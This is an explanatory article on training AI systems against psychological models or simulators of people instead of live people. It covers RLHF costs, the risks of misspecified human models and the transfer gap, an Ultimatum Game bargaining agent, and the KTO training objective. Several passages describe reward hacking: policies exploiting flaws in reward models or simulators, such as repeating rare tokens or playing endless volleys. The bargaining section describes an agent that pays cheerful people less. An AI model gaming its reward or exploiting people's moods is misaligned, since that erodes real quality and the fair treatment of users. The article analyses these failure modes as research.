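# Training AI against psychological models of people instead of live people

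## What it means to train against a model of people

An AI system that deals with people, such as a tutor, a bargaining program or a chat assistant, normally learns from their reactions, which are slow and expensive to collect. Some researchers therefore let the system practise on a computational model of how people choose, learn or form beliefs, and bring in real people late, or only for a final test. *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish, 2022) proposed this as a way to make training cheaper and faster. The approach works only if a system that does well against the model also does well with the people the model stands for.

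### Why feedback from people is scarce

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the system observes its situation, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The policy, usually a neural network, is the rule that picks the actions, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. Nobody has a formula for how clear an explanation is or how fair an offer is, so for such tasks the reward has to come from people, directly or indirectly.

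Asking a person to score every action is out of the question. Such systems can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, judged direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for that reason. In their method, people watched pairs of clips of an agent playing an Atari game or moving a simulated robot, each clip one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the picks, and the policy trained on the reward model's output. If $R(\sigma)$ is the predicted reward summed over a clip $\sigma$, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

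$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^2)}}$$

Equal sums give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the simulated robot tasks. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

Developers of language models adopted the same method under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but human labels cost them more. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of clips took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Comparing two long written answers takes longer than comparing two short clips of a video game. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the cost of a single human preference label for a language model at a dollar or more, sometimes above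 ten, compared with less than a cent for a label from another AI model. A smaller contract with a data vendor costs about $500,000, with deliveries spread over perhaps six weeks. The labels also become less useful during training, because the most useful comparisons are between outputs of the current model, which keeps changing.

Training with live people is harder when the task involves repeated interaction, such as conversation or coaching, because a person has to stay and respond to whatever the half-trained system does. *Using Cognitive Models to Train Warm Start Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a cold-start problem, in which a new system must bother many users before it works well, and in some settings a wrong interaction can do serious harm. Old records often don't help. For a system that sends phone notifications to encourage exercise,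 the researchers had a large data set of people's runs, but it didn't record how notifications affected anyone.

### Three kinds of stand-in

A cognitive model is a set of equations or a program that someone proposes as a theory of a mental process. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, illustrate the idea with a person choosing repeatedly between two slot machines. In the Rescorla–Wagner model of learning, the person keeps a running value $Q$ for each machine and, after a payout $r$, updates the value of the machine just played:

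$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q + \alpha\,(r - Q)$$

With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.3, a machine's estimated value $Q$ rises from 0 to 0.3 after it pays out 1, then falls to 0.21 if it next pays nothing. The chance of choosing a machine is proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $\beta$ sets how consistently the person favors the machine with the higher value. Because the model describes a person with only two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, it is easy to fit and to find fault with, but it is useful only for choices of this sort.

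A learned human model is a neural network fitted to records of what people did, such as their moves in a game or their side of many conversations with a chatbot. It contains little or no psychological theory. It can cover much richer behaviour than two equations can, provided the records cover it too. Some recent examples add a little psychology. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains a simulated chat user on human conversations, then on a data set in which people also reported why they sent each message and how they reacted to the reply, because ordinary logs mostly omit this information.

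The cheapest option is to tell an ordinary language model to play a person. This needs no human data, but the only reason to expect the model to behave like a person is whatever it absorbed from text. Lambert's rule of thumb for preference data is that human data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic data has low noise and high bias. The same probably applies here. Collecting more labels averages out noise but not bias, so a million answers from a role-playing model can all be wrong in the same direction.

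When either a learned model or a role-playing one takes the user's side of an interaction, it is a user simulator.

### Four jobs a stand-in can do

The most literal role of a simulated user is to be the policy's environment. The policy acts, the simulated user reacts, and the reaction becomes the next situation. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) describes the user in reinforcement learning terms as the transition function, which determines the state that follows from the current state and action. If the simulated user is always polite and predictable, the policy learns in a nearly deterministic environment.

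A model of a person can also supply the reward, by scoring what the policy did. Christiano and colleagues compared human raters with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, in effect a model of a flawless rater. On most of the robot tasks, human labels were 50 to 100 percent as useful as the program's. On a task with a four-legged robot, people did better, apparently because they had been told to favour a robot that stood upright, which turned out to be a helpful hint. On the Atari game Qbert, a policy trained on the program's answers eventually did nearly as well as ordinary reinforcement learning, while one trained on people's answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game confuse viewers. So even on a task as simple as comparing clips, results from the artificial rater were a poor guide to results from people, sometimes too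 low and sometimes too high.

A single simulator can both react to an AI and score it, but skill at one doesn't imply skill at the other. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures two gaps separately. The behavioural gap is the difference between how the simulator and people write and respond, and the evaluative gap is the difference between the ratings they give.

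The remaining two jobs still involve live people. A psychological theory can shape the training objective while people label answers as good or bad. The theory determines how strongly each label changes the policy. For example, if people weigh losses more heavily than gains, a bad label might change the policy more than a good one.

Finally, a model of people can help interpret their feedback. To infer what someone wants from their choices, a system needs an assumption about how people's wants affect what they choose. Standard preference learning already includes one. The formula for comparing clips is a choice rule from mathematical psychology, closely related to the rule in the slot-machine model. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

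### When the model is wrong about people

Misspecification is a mismatch between a model's form or parameters and the people it represents. Some of it is unavoidable, and the damage is easiest to trace when a system interprets feedback. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example on a grid with one reward at the top and another at the bottom. A short-sighted person who looks at most four steps ahead sees only the bottom reward and walks to it. A system that assumes the person is far-sighted but slightly noisy infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one, which may be false. In the simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm than the irrationality itself. When the system assumed the correct kind, some irrational behaviour even made people's preferences easier to infer.

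*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) considers systems that are mistaken about which options a person was choosing among. If a shopper buys the flashy package because they had no way to judge the cheaper one on its merits, the system learns that they like flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the person's feedback is, by their true preferences, the worst of the options the system assumes were available, so the system updates towards the opposite of what they want.

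Hong and Bhatia (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that it is possible to construct tiny biases in behaviour that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They also prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward grows at most linearly with the error in the human model. A better human model should therefore usually make the inferred reward more accurate, but a small error rate in the model does not guarantee a small error in the reward.

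### What validation covers

A model's validated domain is the set of tasks, populations and conditions in which someone has checked its predictions against human data. Researchers usually fit the model's parameters to some of the data and test its predictions on the rest, which typically comes from the same task. A slot-machine model that passes this test can be trusted only for slot machines with similar payouts and people similar to the participants. Zhang and colleagues note that cognitive models by default describe an average person, and that a system that changes how its users think may require further assumptions that no earlier experiment tested.

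Wilson and Collins warn that a model can fit well and still miss the essence of the behaviour. They retell an example in which the good option in a task turns bad partway through. One candidate model tends to repeat past choices, while another stays with an option after a win and switches after a loss. The data come from a learner that mostly repeats its choices, so the repeating model predicts the next choice better. But its equations don't include payouts, so when it runs by itself, it can't adjust when the good option turns bad.

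A standard test doesn't reveal this, because the model receives the person's actual history before each prediction. In training, the history consists of the model's own earlier choices and the policy's actions. A policy trained to influence the repeating model through payouts would learn that they have no effect. Wilson and Collins therefore recommend letting the fitted model run freely and checking whether its simulated behaviour shows the same patterns as the human data. This check matters more than the standard test when the model will serve as an environment.

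### Why an accurate model can train a bad policy

Even if the model passes both checks, training against it can still go wrong, because training is a search and does not sample situations the way an experiment does.

As the policy changes, it produces situations that were rare or absent in the data used to build the model, a problem called distribution shift. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they fitted a reward model only to comparisons from the start of training. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and played endless identical volleys. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented such failures. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*: a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark of other models' outputs may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the outputs of the policy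 in training.

The search also favours whatever the model scores too highly. Model exploitation means scoring well through errors or quirks that real people do not share. Lambert mentions language models that repeat rare tokens (fragments of text) because a flaw in the reward model gives them high scores. Typically, the reward keeps rising while real quality peaks and then declines. A common defence is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point. This keeps the policy closer to familiar behaviour but also limits how far it can improve.

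Some of this happens even if the model has no systematic flaw. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even when every estimate is unbiased. For example, if three options are all worth exactly zero and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages about 0.85. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest one tends to have a positive error.

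A model can rank every output correctly and still work poorly for training. Razin and colleagues prove that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the outputs a policy is likely to produce, the policy improves very slowly. The time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of those scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises this lower bound tenfold. Accuracy measures only whether outputs are in the right order, not how far apart their scores are, so a less accurate model whose scores are more spread out can work better for training.

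### The transfer gap

The transfer gap is a policy's score against the model minus its score with real people. Here is an invented example with three policies:

| Policy | True value with people | Score against the model | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Training picks C, the worst of the three, whose true value is 0.10 lower than A's. Suppose we add 97 more policies, each with a true value below 0.60, and the model rates each within 0.02 of its true value. Training still picks C, even though the model's average error over the hundred policies is now at most about 0.022, which would look excellent in a validation study.

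The size of the gap alone doesn't show whether training worked. If the model overrated every policy by 0.20, every policy would have a gap of 0.20, but training would still choose A. A useless policy can also have no gap at all, if the model scores it accurately. To tell whether training worked, real people need to judge both the trained system and an alternative, such as the untrained system. The gap is also meaningful only if the model's score and people's score are on the same scale.

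To judge a case, a reader needs to know what the model predicts (choices, response times, beliefs, whole messages), in which tasks and populations those predictions were checked, and which of the four jobs the model did in training. The reader also needs to know whether anyone tested the trained AI with real people and, if so, how large the transfer gap was. Even if the AI scores well against the model, a study that stops there hasn't measured the gap.

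## A bargaining agent trained against a model of the Ultimatum Game responder

The bargaining experiment by Nobandegani and colleagues is a very simple case of training against a cognitive model. The agent plays the proposer in the Ultimatum Game, suggesting how to split a sum of money with a simulated responder. It chooses one number, and the game ends when the responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, each player gets the suggested share; otherwise, neither gets anything.

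A responder who wanted only money would accept any offer above zero. Real proposers mostly offer about half, which responders almost always accept. Responders often reject offers below 30%. Acceptance rates differ a lot between experiments. In *Influences of State and Trait Affect on Behavior, Feedback-Related Negativity, and P3b* (Riepl, Mussel and colleagues, 2016), 40 people accepted 98.6% of even splits, 83.4% of offers of 30%, and 29.4% of offers of 10%. In *The Benefit of Gratitude*, people also accepted 98.6% of even splits, but only 46.4% of offers of 30%.

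### How the simulated responder decides

The simulated responder comes from Nobandegani, Destais and Shultz (2020), in *A Resource-Rational Process Model of Fairness in the Ultimatum Game*. They call the underlying theory sample-based expected utility. The responder has a rough expectation of the offer, in the form of a probability distribution, and accepts if the offer seems better than that. Formally, the responder estimates

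$$\mathbb{E}[u(\text{offer}) - u(\text{expectation})]$$

and accepts if the estimate is positive. The function $u$ turns money into subjective value: a gain of $x$ is worth $x^{0.85}$, and a loss of $x$ is worth $-\lambda x^{0.95}$. The number $\lambda$ sets loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains.

The responder estimates the average from a few samples, usually just one, and it draws large gains and losses more often than their probability warrants. With one sample, the chance of drawing an outcome with probability $p$ and utility $u$ is proportional to $p\sqrt{|u|(1+|u|)}$, and the responder accepts if the outcome it draws is a gain.

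Suppose a responder thinks offers of \$3 and \$5 are equally likely and then receives \$4. This is a gain of \$1 compared with \$3, with utility $1$, or a loss of \$1 compared with \$5, with utility $-\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 1, the gain and the loss are equally likely to come up, and the responder accepts half the time. If $\lambda$ is 2, the loss comes up more often and acceptance falls to 37%. If $\lambda$ is 5, acceptance falls to 21%. An offer of \$6 is more than both expected offers, so the responder accepts it whatever $\lambda$ is.

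Lizotte, Nobandegani and Shultz (2021), in *Emotions in Games*, model mood by setting $\lambda$ to 1 for happiness, 2 for a neutral mood, 3 for sadness, 4 for anger and 5 for disgust. They assume only the order of these values, and they report that any values in that order reproduce the direction of the effects they wanted to explain.

The evidence for the rest of the model is also mostly about the direction of effects rather than their size. Nobandegani and colleagues compared the model with an experiment in which some people learned that earlier offers had averaged about 4 euros and others that they had averaged about 7. The rank correlation between the model's acceptance rates and people's was 1. But rank correlation doesn't measure how high the rates are, so almost any model in which people accept better offers more often would do well. A test of time pressure provides more evidence about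 levels. People with ten seconds to decide accepted everything above 45% of the money, and people with 100 seconds accepted everything above 15%. The model's thresholds were 45% with one sample and 22% with 100 samples.

### How the agent learns what to offer

The agent can offer any multiple of 10% from nothing to the whole sum, which makes 11 options. It learns by Thompson sampling, a method for choosing among options with unknown payoffs. For each offer $a$, the agent keeps a count of acceptances, $S_a$, and a count of rejections, $F_a$, both starting at zero. Each round then goes as follows:

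1. For every offer, the agent draws a random guess $\beta_a$ at the acceptance rate from the distribution $\text{Beta}(S_a+1, F_a+1)$. It multiplies the guess by $u(T-a)$, the utility of what it would keep from the total $T$.
2. It picks the offer with the highest product.
3. It makes that offer to the simulated responder.
4. If the responder accepts, the agent adds 1 to $S_a$ for that offer. Otherwise it adds 1 to $F_a$.

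At the start, every guess is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, so the agent tries many different offers. After an offer has been accepted eight times and rejected twice, the agent's guesses for it average 0.75, and they cluster more tightly as the counts grow. The agent chooses offers with low payoffs less and less often. Oddly, $u$ is the responder's utility function, so the agent values its own share as the simulated person would.

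Nobandegani and colleagues ran ten agents for 10,000 rounds against a neutral responder, and the agents settled on offering 50%. They then ran ten agents for 100,000 rounds against a responder in a negative mood and ten against one in a positive mood. The agents settled on offering 60% to the responder in a negative mood and 40% to the one in a positive mood.

This table uses a pot of 100 and invented acceptance rates to show why a happier responder gets a smaller offer. Each cell gives the acceptance rate, then the agent's average payoff, which is that rate times the amount the agent keeps.

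| Offer | Agent keeps | Neutral | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 40%: 28.0 | 60%: 42.0 | 15%: 10.5 |
| 40 | 60 | 70%: 42.0 | **90%: 54.0** | 35%: 21.0 |
| 50 | 50 | **95%: 47.5** | 98%: 49.0 | 70%: 35.0 |
| 60 | 40 | 99%: 39.6 | 99%: 39.6 | **95%: 38.0** |

The happy responder would accept an even split almost every time, but the agent does better by keeping 60 and occasionally losing a deal. The unhappy responder rejects so many even splits that the agent does better by giving up another 10. Scoring the agent's share with $u$ instead of money doesn't change the three winning offers.

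### Is this learning about fairness?

Nobandegani and colleagues describe their agents as learning about fairness. They also say the offers are rational for an agent maximising its own reward, which I think is the accurate description. The agent's score doesn't depend on what the responder receives. The agent offers 50% because the responder is likely to reject lower offers, and it lowers its offer when the responder becomes less likely to reject. In the invented example, the happy responder earns 36 on average and the unhappy one 57. An agent that pays people less because they are cheerful is mildly exploiting them for its own gain.

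The simulated responder has no concern for fairness either. Its rejections can arise from pure self-interest, given what it expected, and the 2020 paper presents this as a strength of the model.

The algorithm has no input for emotion, so the claim that the agents adapt to the responder's emotional state also needs qualifying. Each run used a responder in a single mood, and the agent chose its offers using only how often the responder had accepted each one. An agent trained on happy responders would offer 40% to an angry one, and would change its offer only after enough rejections. In a 2023 workshop version of the work, Nobandegani and colleagues describe displayed emotion as "implicit human feedback", but they report the same experiment, in which the responder displays no emotion. Using these policies with people would require a way to recognise a person's mood and pick the matching policy.

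### How the offers might fare with people

None of the trained agents played against a person, so the experiment did not measure a transfer gap. Human acceptance rates from other studies allow a rough check, using the same multiplication as in the table. With the rates from Riepl and colleagues, an agent with a pot of 100 would average 49 from even splits, 58 from offers of 30%, and 26 from offers of 10%, so offers of 30% would earn the most. With the rates from *The Benefit of Gratitude*, offers of 30% would average only 32, and even splits would earn the most. Whether an even split is the most profitable offer therefore depends on the people and the setting. Riepl and colleagues had each person answer 360 offers from pots of ten euro cents, which may have made them more tolerant of low offers.

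The 60% offer looks worse. With the utility function above, an agent prefers offering 60% to offering 50% only if the responder rejects at least 17% of even splits. *Negative incidental emotions augment fairness sensitivity* (Liu, Chai and Yu, 2016) reports three experiments in which people saw an emotional face before each offer and rejected only 1% to 3% of roughly even splits. With responders like these, offering 60% instead of 50% would cost the agent about a fifth of its earnings. The simulated unhappy responder probably rejects offers too readily.

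Liu and colleagues found that negative faces made people reject unfair offers more often, but only by 3 to 5 percentage points. Happy faces had no detectable effect. A glimpse of a face is a weak way to change someone's mood, but anger made no significant difference even when Riepl and colleagues induced it with film clips. Happiness made a difference only for offers of 10%, where it raised acceptance from 27.5% to 33.7%, which is still far too low to make such an offer worthwhile.

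Research on how emotion affects acceptance is also less consistent than the model implies. Lizotte and colleagues cite an experiment with a disgusting smell as evidence that disgust lowers acceptance, while Liu and colleagues report that people in the smelly room rejected fewer unfair offers. Temperament may even have the opposite effect from passing mood. In *I'm Worth More than That*, people with a more positive disposition rejected more unfair offers, with a correlation of 0.48. An agent that made low offers to everyone who seemed cheerful could lose many deals.

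### The case for simulated people

The three sets of runs by Nobandegani and colleagues used 2.1 million simulated decisions, more than anyone would collect from people. But the simulator saves less data collection than that, because the agent needs only 11 acceptance rates in this game. Riepl and colleagues collected 14,400 real decisions from 40 people, more than a single agent used in the neutral condition. A simulator should save more in tasks with too many different situations to measure one by one.

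The 2023 version adds safety to the arguments about cost and speed, since a half-trained agent can't upset or harm a simulated person. It also argues that designers could adjust the model to individuals or to particular emotions to train a more personal agent. Its most distinctive argument is that, because the model describes causes, a designer can change the responder's expectations or time to think and see what would have happened, which a record of past choices can't show. This works only if the model has the causes right, and matching the order of acceptance rates is weak evidence of that.

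The paper compares its approach to AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which improved by playing against itself in a simulator. A Go simulator is exact because it only has to implement the rules of Go, whereas the responder model is a theory that may be wrong. The agent cannot detect errors in that theory during training.

### Pretraining on a model, then continuing with people

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues had made a more cautious proposal to train an agent on a cognitive model first, then let it keep learning from real users. They call this a warm start. The cognitive model has to be good enough to give the agent a sensible first policy, and later experience can correct some of its errors. They warn that the agent's effectiveness still depends on how valid the model is, and recommend using models already tested on people.

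One of their two examples is a driving assistant that helps keep a car in its lane, but only when the driver is distracted. They planned to simulate the driver with ACT-R, a general computer model of human perception, memory and action, and to train the assistant on the simulated driving. They also planned to test it with people in a driving simulator, but had not yet done so.

The other example, the exercise-notification app, got further. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing Adaptive Notifications in Mobile Health Interventions Systems*, built a simulated runner with three main parts:

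- **Memory:** a notification brings running fully to mind, and the thought then fades by a fifth at each step.
- **Urge:** the desire to run drops after a run and recovers steadily.
- **Context:** the time and weather make a run more or less likely, based on about 406,000 runs by more than 10,000 Dutch app users.

The agent decided every hour from 8:00 to 20:00 whether to send a notification, with at most 14 a week, and earned a reward of 1 if the simulated person ran within the hour. It learned to wait for good conditions and to send nothing after a run, and it beat random and fixed schedules. But the running data included no notifications, so their effect on the simulated runner came entirely from the theory of memory. The comparison shows that the agent learned to exploit the simulator's assumptions, which may not hold for people.

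The researchers then tried a pretrained policy on real phones. *Reinforcement Learning to Send Reminders at Right Moments in Smartphone Exercise Application* (Wang, Sporrel and colleagues, 2021) analyses data from seven people who received the policy's reminders for one week. The app sent 79 reminders, and people tapped on 18. About 19% of all reminders drew a reaction within 50 minutes. The abstract gives 83.3%, which is the share of tapped reminders only.

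Four of the week's six walks or runs began within five hours of a reminder, which is roughly what chance could produce. Each person received about 11 reminders, and the five-hour windows after them could cover up to two-thirds of the hours in which the app was allowed to send reminders.

A comparison from the same trial was inconclusive. In *Just-in-Time Prompts for Running, Walking, and Performing Strength Exercises*, Sporrel, Wang and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 23 people to an app with learned timing or an otherwise identical app with random timing. They found no difference in physical activity, but only 13 people had usable activity data. A software fault also kept the learned-timing group from receiving any reminders until the last of the four weeks. One week was too short for the policy to adjust to each person, so the second stage of the warm start, learning from real users,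 never took place.

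## Prospect theory inside a language model's training objective

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method for training language models on answers that raters mark as good or bad. A formula adapted from prospect theory, a theory of how people choose between gambles, sets how strongly each mark changes the model. Unlike the bargaining and exercise experiments, which used a psychological theory to generate a simulated person's reactions, KTO doesn't simulate a person.

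Errors in prospect theory are less dangerous in a training objective than in a simulated person. If the theory is wrong about raters, training still favors the outputs they marked as good, but it gives some of their marks too much or too little weight. For the same reason, a good result with KTO is only weak evidence for the theory.

### Prospect theory

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to explain why people turn down many gambles that would make them money on average. They revised it in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992). In the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, usually what they already have. A gain of $x$ has the felt value $x^{\alpha}$, and a loss of $x$ has the felt value $-\lambda x^{\alpha}$. The exponent $\alpha$ makes a second \$100 add less than the first, and $\lambda$ sets loss aversion,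 which is how many times more a loss weighs than an equal gain. The 1992 paper's median estimates were 0.88 for $\alpha$ and 2.25 for $\lambda$. The simulated responder in the Ultimatum Game used a curve of the same family.

People also act as if probabilities were different from the stated ones. A probability $p$ counts as

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

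with a median $\gamma$ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A 1% chance of a gain counts as about 5.5%, and a 99% chance as about 91%. If a gamble has several possible gains, the formula applies to the chance of doing at least that well. Take a 20% chance of \$100 and a 60% chance of \$50. The \$100 gets a weight of 0.26, and the \$50 gets $w(0.8) - w(0.2)$, or 0.35. The best outcome counts for more than its probability and the middling one for much less.

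Now take a coin toss for \$100. Winning has a felt value of 57.5 and losing has one of −129.5. The even chance counts as 0.42 for the gain and 0.45 for the loss, so the whole gamble has a felt value of

$$0.42 \times 57.5 - 0.45 \times 129.5 \approx -34.6$$

(computed before rounding the weights). That is about as bad as losing \$22 for certain, although the gamble breaks even on average. The median person would need a possible win of about \$274 to accept a possible loss of \$100.

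Those medians come from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, and the estimates varied from one student to the next.

### From gambles to answers

When KTO appeared, many developers were using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the DPO loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(y_w) - r(y_l)]\big)$$

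where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic curve, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape. DPO needs somebody to compare two answers to the same prompt. KTO needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, which is cheaper to collect and which many products collect already.

Both methods measure an answer's reward as a log-ratio:

$$r(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

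Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before training. The value of $r$ is 0.69 if training doubles an answer's probability and −0.69 if training halves it. KTO uses $r$ where prospect theory uses the dollars won or lost in a gamble.

KTO also needs a reference point, $z_0$. Ethayarajh and colleagues assume that people judge an answer against everything the model might have written, so they set $z_0$ to the average of $r$ over the model's own answers. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. Generating new answers at every step would be slow, so the program pairs each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages $r$ over these mismatched pairs, and replaces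 a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased, but Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that a person's reference point would also be biased, towards whatever the person had rated recently.

The model gains nothing from raising the probability of good answers through a crude change that raises the reference point $z_0$ just as much, because $r - z_0$ doesn't grow. To make progress, it has to learn what distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

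The original power function is numerically unstable in training, so KTO replaces it with the logistic curve. The value of an answer is

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma(\beta(r - z_0)) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(z_0 - r)) & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

and the loss is $\lambda_D - v$ or $\lambda_U - v$, averaged over all the answers. The number $\beta$ sets how soon the curve levels off. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$, for desirable and undesirable answers, replace the single loss-aversion number.

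Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, both weights are 1, and $z_0$ is 2. Training has raised $r$ to 5 for a good answer and lowered it to −3 for a bad one. For the good answer, $\sigma(0.1 \times 3)$ is 0.574, so the loss is 0.426. For the bad answer, $\sigma(0.1 \times 5)$ is 0.622, so the loss is 0.378. The average loss is 0.402. If training had raised $r$ to 5 for the bad answer as well, its loss would have been 0.574.

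### How much each label counts

The slope of the loss determines how strongly a label changes the model. The effect is proportional to $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$ in KTO, where $u$ is $\beta(r - z_0)$ for a good answer. It is proportional to $1-\sigma(u)$ in DPO, where $u$ is $\beta$ times the preferred answer's $r$ minus the rejected answer's. A negative $u$ means that the model's scores currently contradict the rater's label.

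| $u$ | Push in KTO | Push in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −1 | 0.197 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.269 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

DPO updates the model most on the labels that differ most from the model's own predictions, while KTO barely updates on them. KTO's approach helps if the rater clicked the wrong button, but hurts if the label is correct and hard for the model to learn.

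The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ also scale the push. Setting $\lambda_U$ above $\lambda_D$ would express loss aversion, but both are 1 by default, so a bad label counts as much as a good one. When one kind of label is rarer, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend raising its weight until the good labels together count between 1 and 1.5 times as much as the bad ones. With one good answer for every ten bad ones, for example, $\lambda_D$ would be between 10 and 15 and $\lambda_U$ would be 1. They suggest that giving the bad labels more total weight may work better where avoiding harm matters more, as in preventing toxic output.

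"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" also reports the effect of giving answers labeled bad twice the weight of answers labeled good, which is close to the ratio of 2.25 from the gambling experiments. Scores fell from 52.6 to 30.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 53.5 to 47.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A coding score rose slightly. These tests measure ability, though, and raters might still prefer a model trained to put more weight on avoiding bad answers.

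DPO is closer to prospect theory in this respect than default KTO. Read as a value curve, DPO's loss is 2.7 times as steep at −1 as at 1, as the table shows, although nobody designed it to be loss-averse. KTO's default curve is equally steep at both points. KTO also sets its weights by the rater's label rather than by which side of the reference point the answer falls on. An answer labeled good with $r$ below $z_0$ should count as a loss, but it gets the weight for gains. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a fix to future work.

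### KTO and DPO in practice

In 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO beat DPO on Llama models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters when they split preference pairs into single labelled answers and skipped the usual fine-tuning on example answers. The two methods did about equally well on the older Pythia models. On another model, replacing DPO with KTO raised the GSM8K score from 40.0 to 53.5, and the score was still 50.0 when KTO used only one answer from each pair. KTO could also match DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers.

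Workers at an annotation service also compared answers from two trained models with answers from the data set, 214 times for each model. They preferred the KTO model's answer 72.9% of the time and the DPO model's 62.1% of the time, a statistically significant difference. With GPT-4 as the judge, the figures were 65.2% and 60.0%, and the difference was not significant. So GPT-4 understated KTO's advantage over DPO among human judges, at least for single replies in this data set.

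More recent comparisons are less favourable to KTO. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained models of four sizes with the same code and data, changing only the method. On GSM8K, KTO scored 2 points above DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and nearly 4 points below it at 7 billion. In a separate test with five runs per method, none of 19 alternatives, including KTO, was significantly better than DPO. Li estimates that the choice of loss function typically changes scores by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 50 for model size. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, compared both methods on a reasoning model in preliminary tests. DPO did consistently better, so they used it for the rest of the study.

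KTO did well in one safety comparison but transferred badly on summaries. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on labelled answers about cybercrime and tested them on prompts about violence. With KTO, 76.5% of one model's responses passed an automatic safety check, compared with 58.1% with DPO. On summaries, a KTO model trained on Reddit posts did 38 points worse on news articles, according to an AI judge. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that how a developer adapts the model to the new domain often matters more than the choice of objective.

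Developers still use KTO, mainly because it suits the form of their data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends it for thumbs-up and thumbs-down data without matched pairs, especially when one kind of label dominates. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on it to train models that write code. In such work, the labels can come from running the code instead of from people, but KTO still weights them with a formula meant to describe human judgment.

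### Psychology or a well-shaped loss?

The best evidence for the psychology comes from experiments in which Ethayarajh and colleagues removed or changed parts of KTO. Without the reference point, scores on GSM8K and BIG-Bench Hard fell by about 4 points each. With a curve that flattens only for gains, as in DPO, GSM8K fell by 11 points and BIG-Bench Hard by 9. With a straight line instead of a curve, the BIG-Bench Hard score fell from 52.6 to 6.1. So two central features of prospect theory helped: a reference point and a curve that flattens for both gains and losses.

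But a curve that flattens in both directions also has a purely statistical advantage. With equal weights, KTO's loss for an answer labelled good and its loss for the same answer labelled bad always add up to 1. Suppose a fifth of the labels are wrong at random. If the loss with the correct label is $\ell$, the expected loss is

$$0.8\,\ell + 0.2\,(1-\ell) = 0.2 + 0.6\,\ell$$

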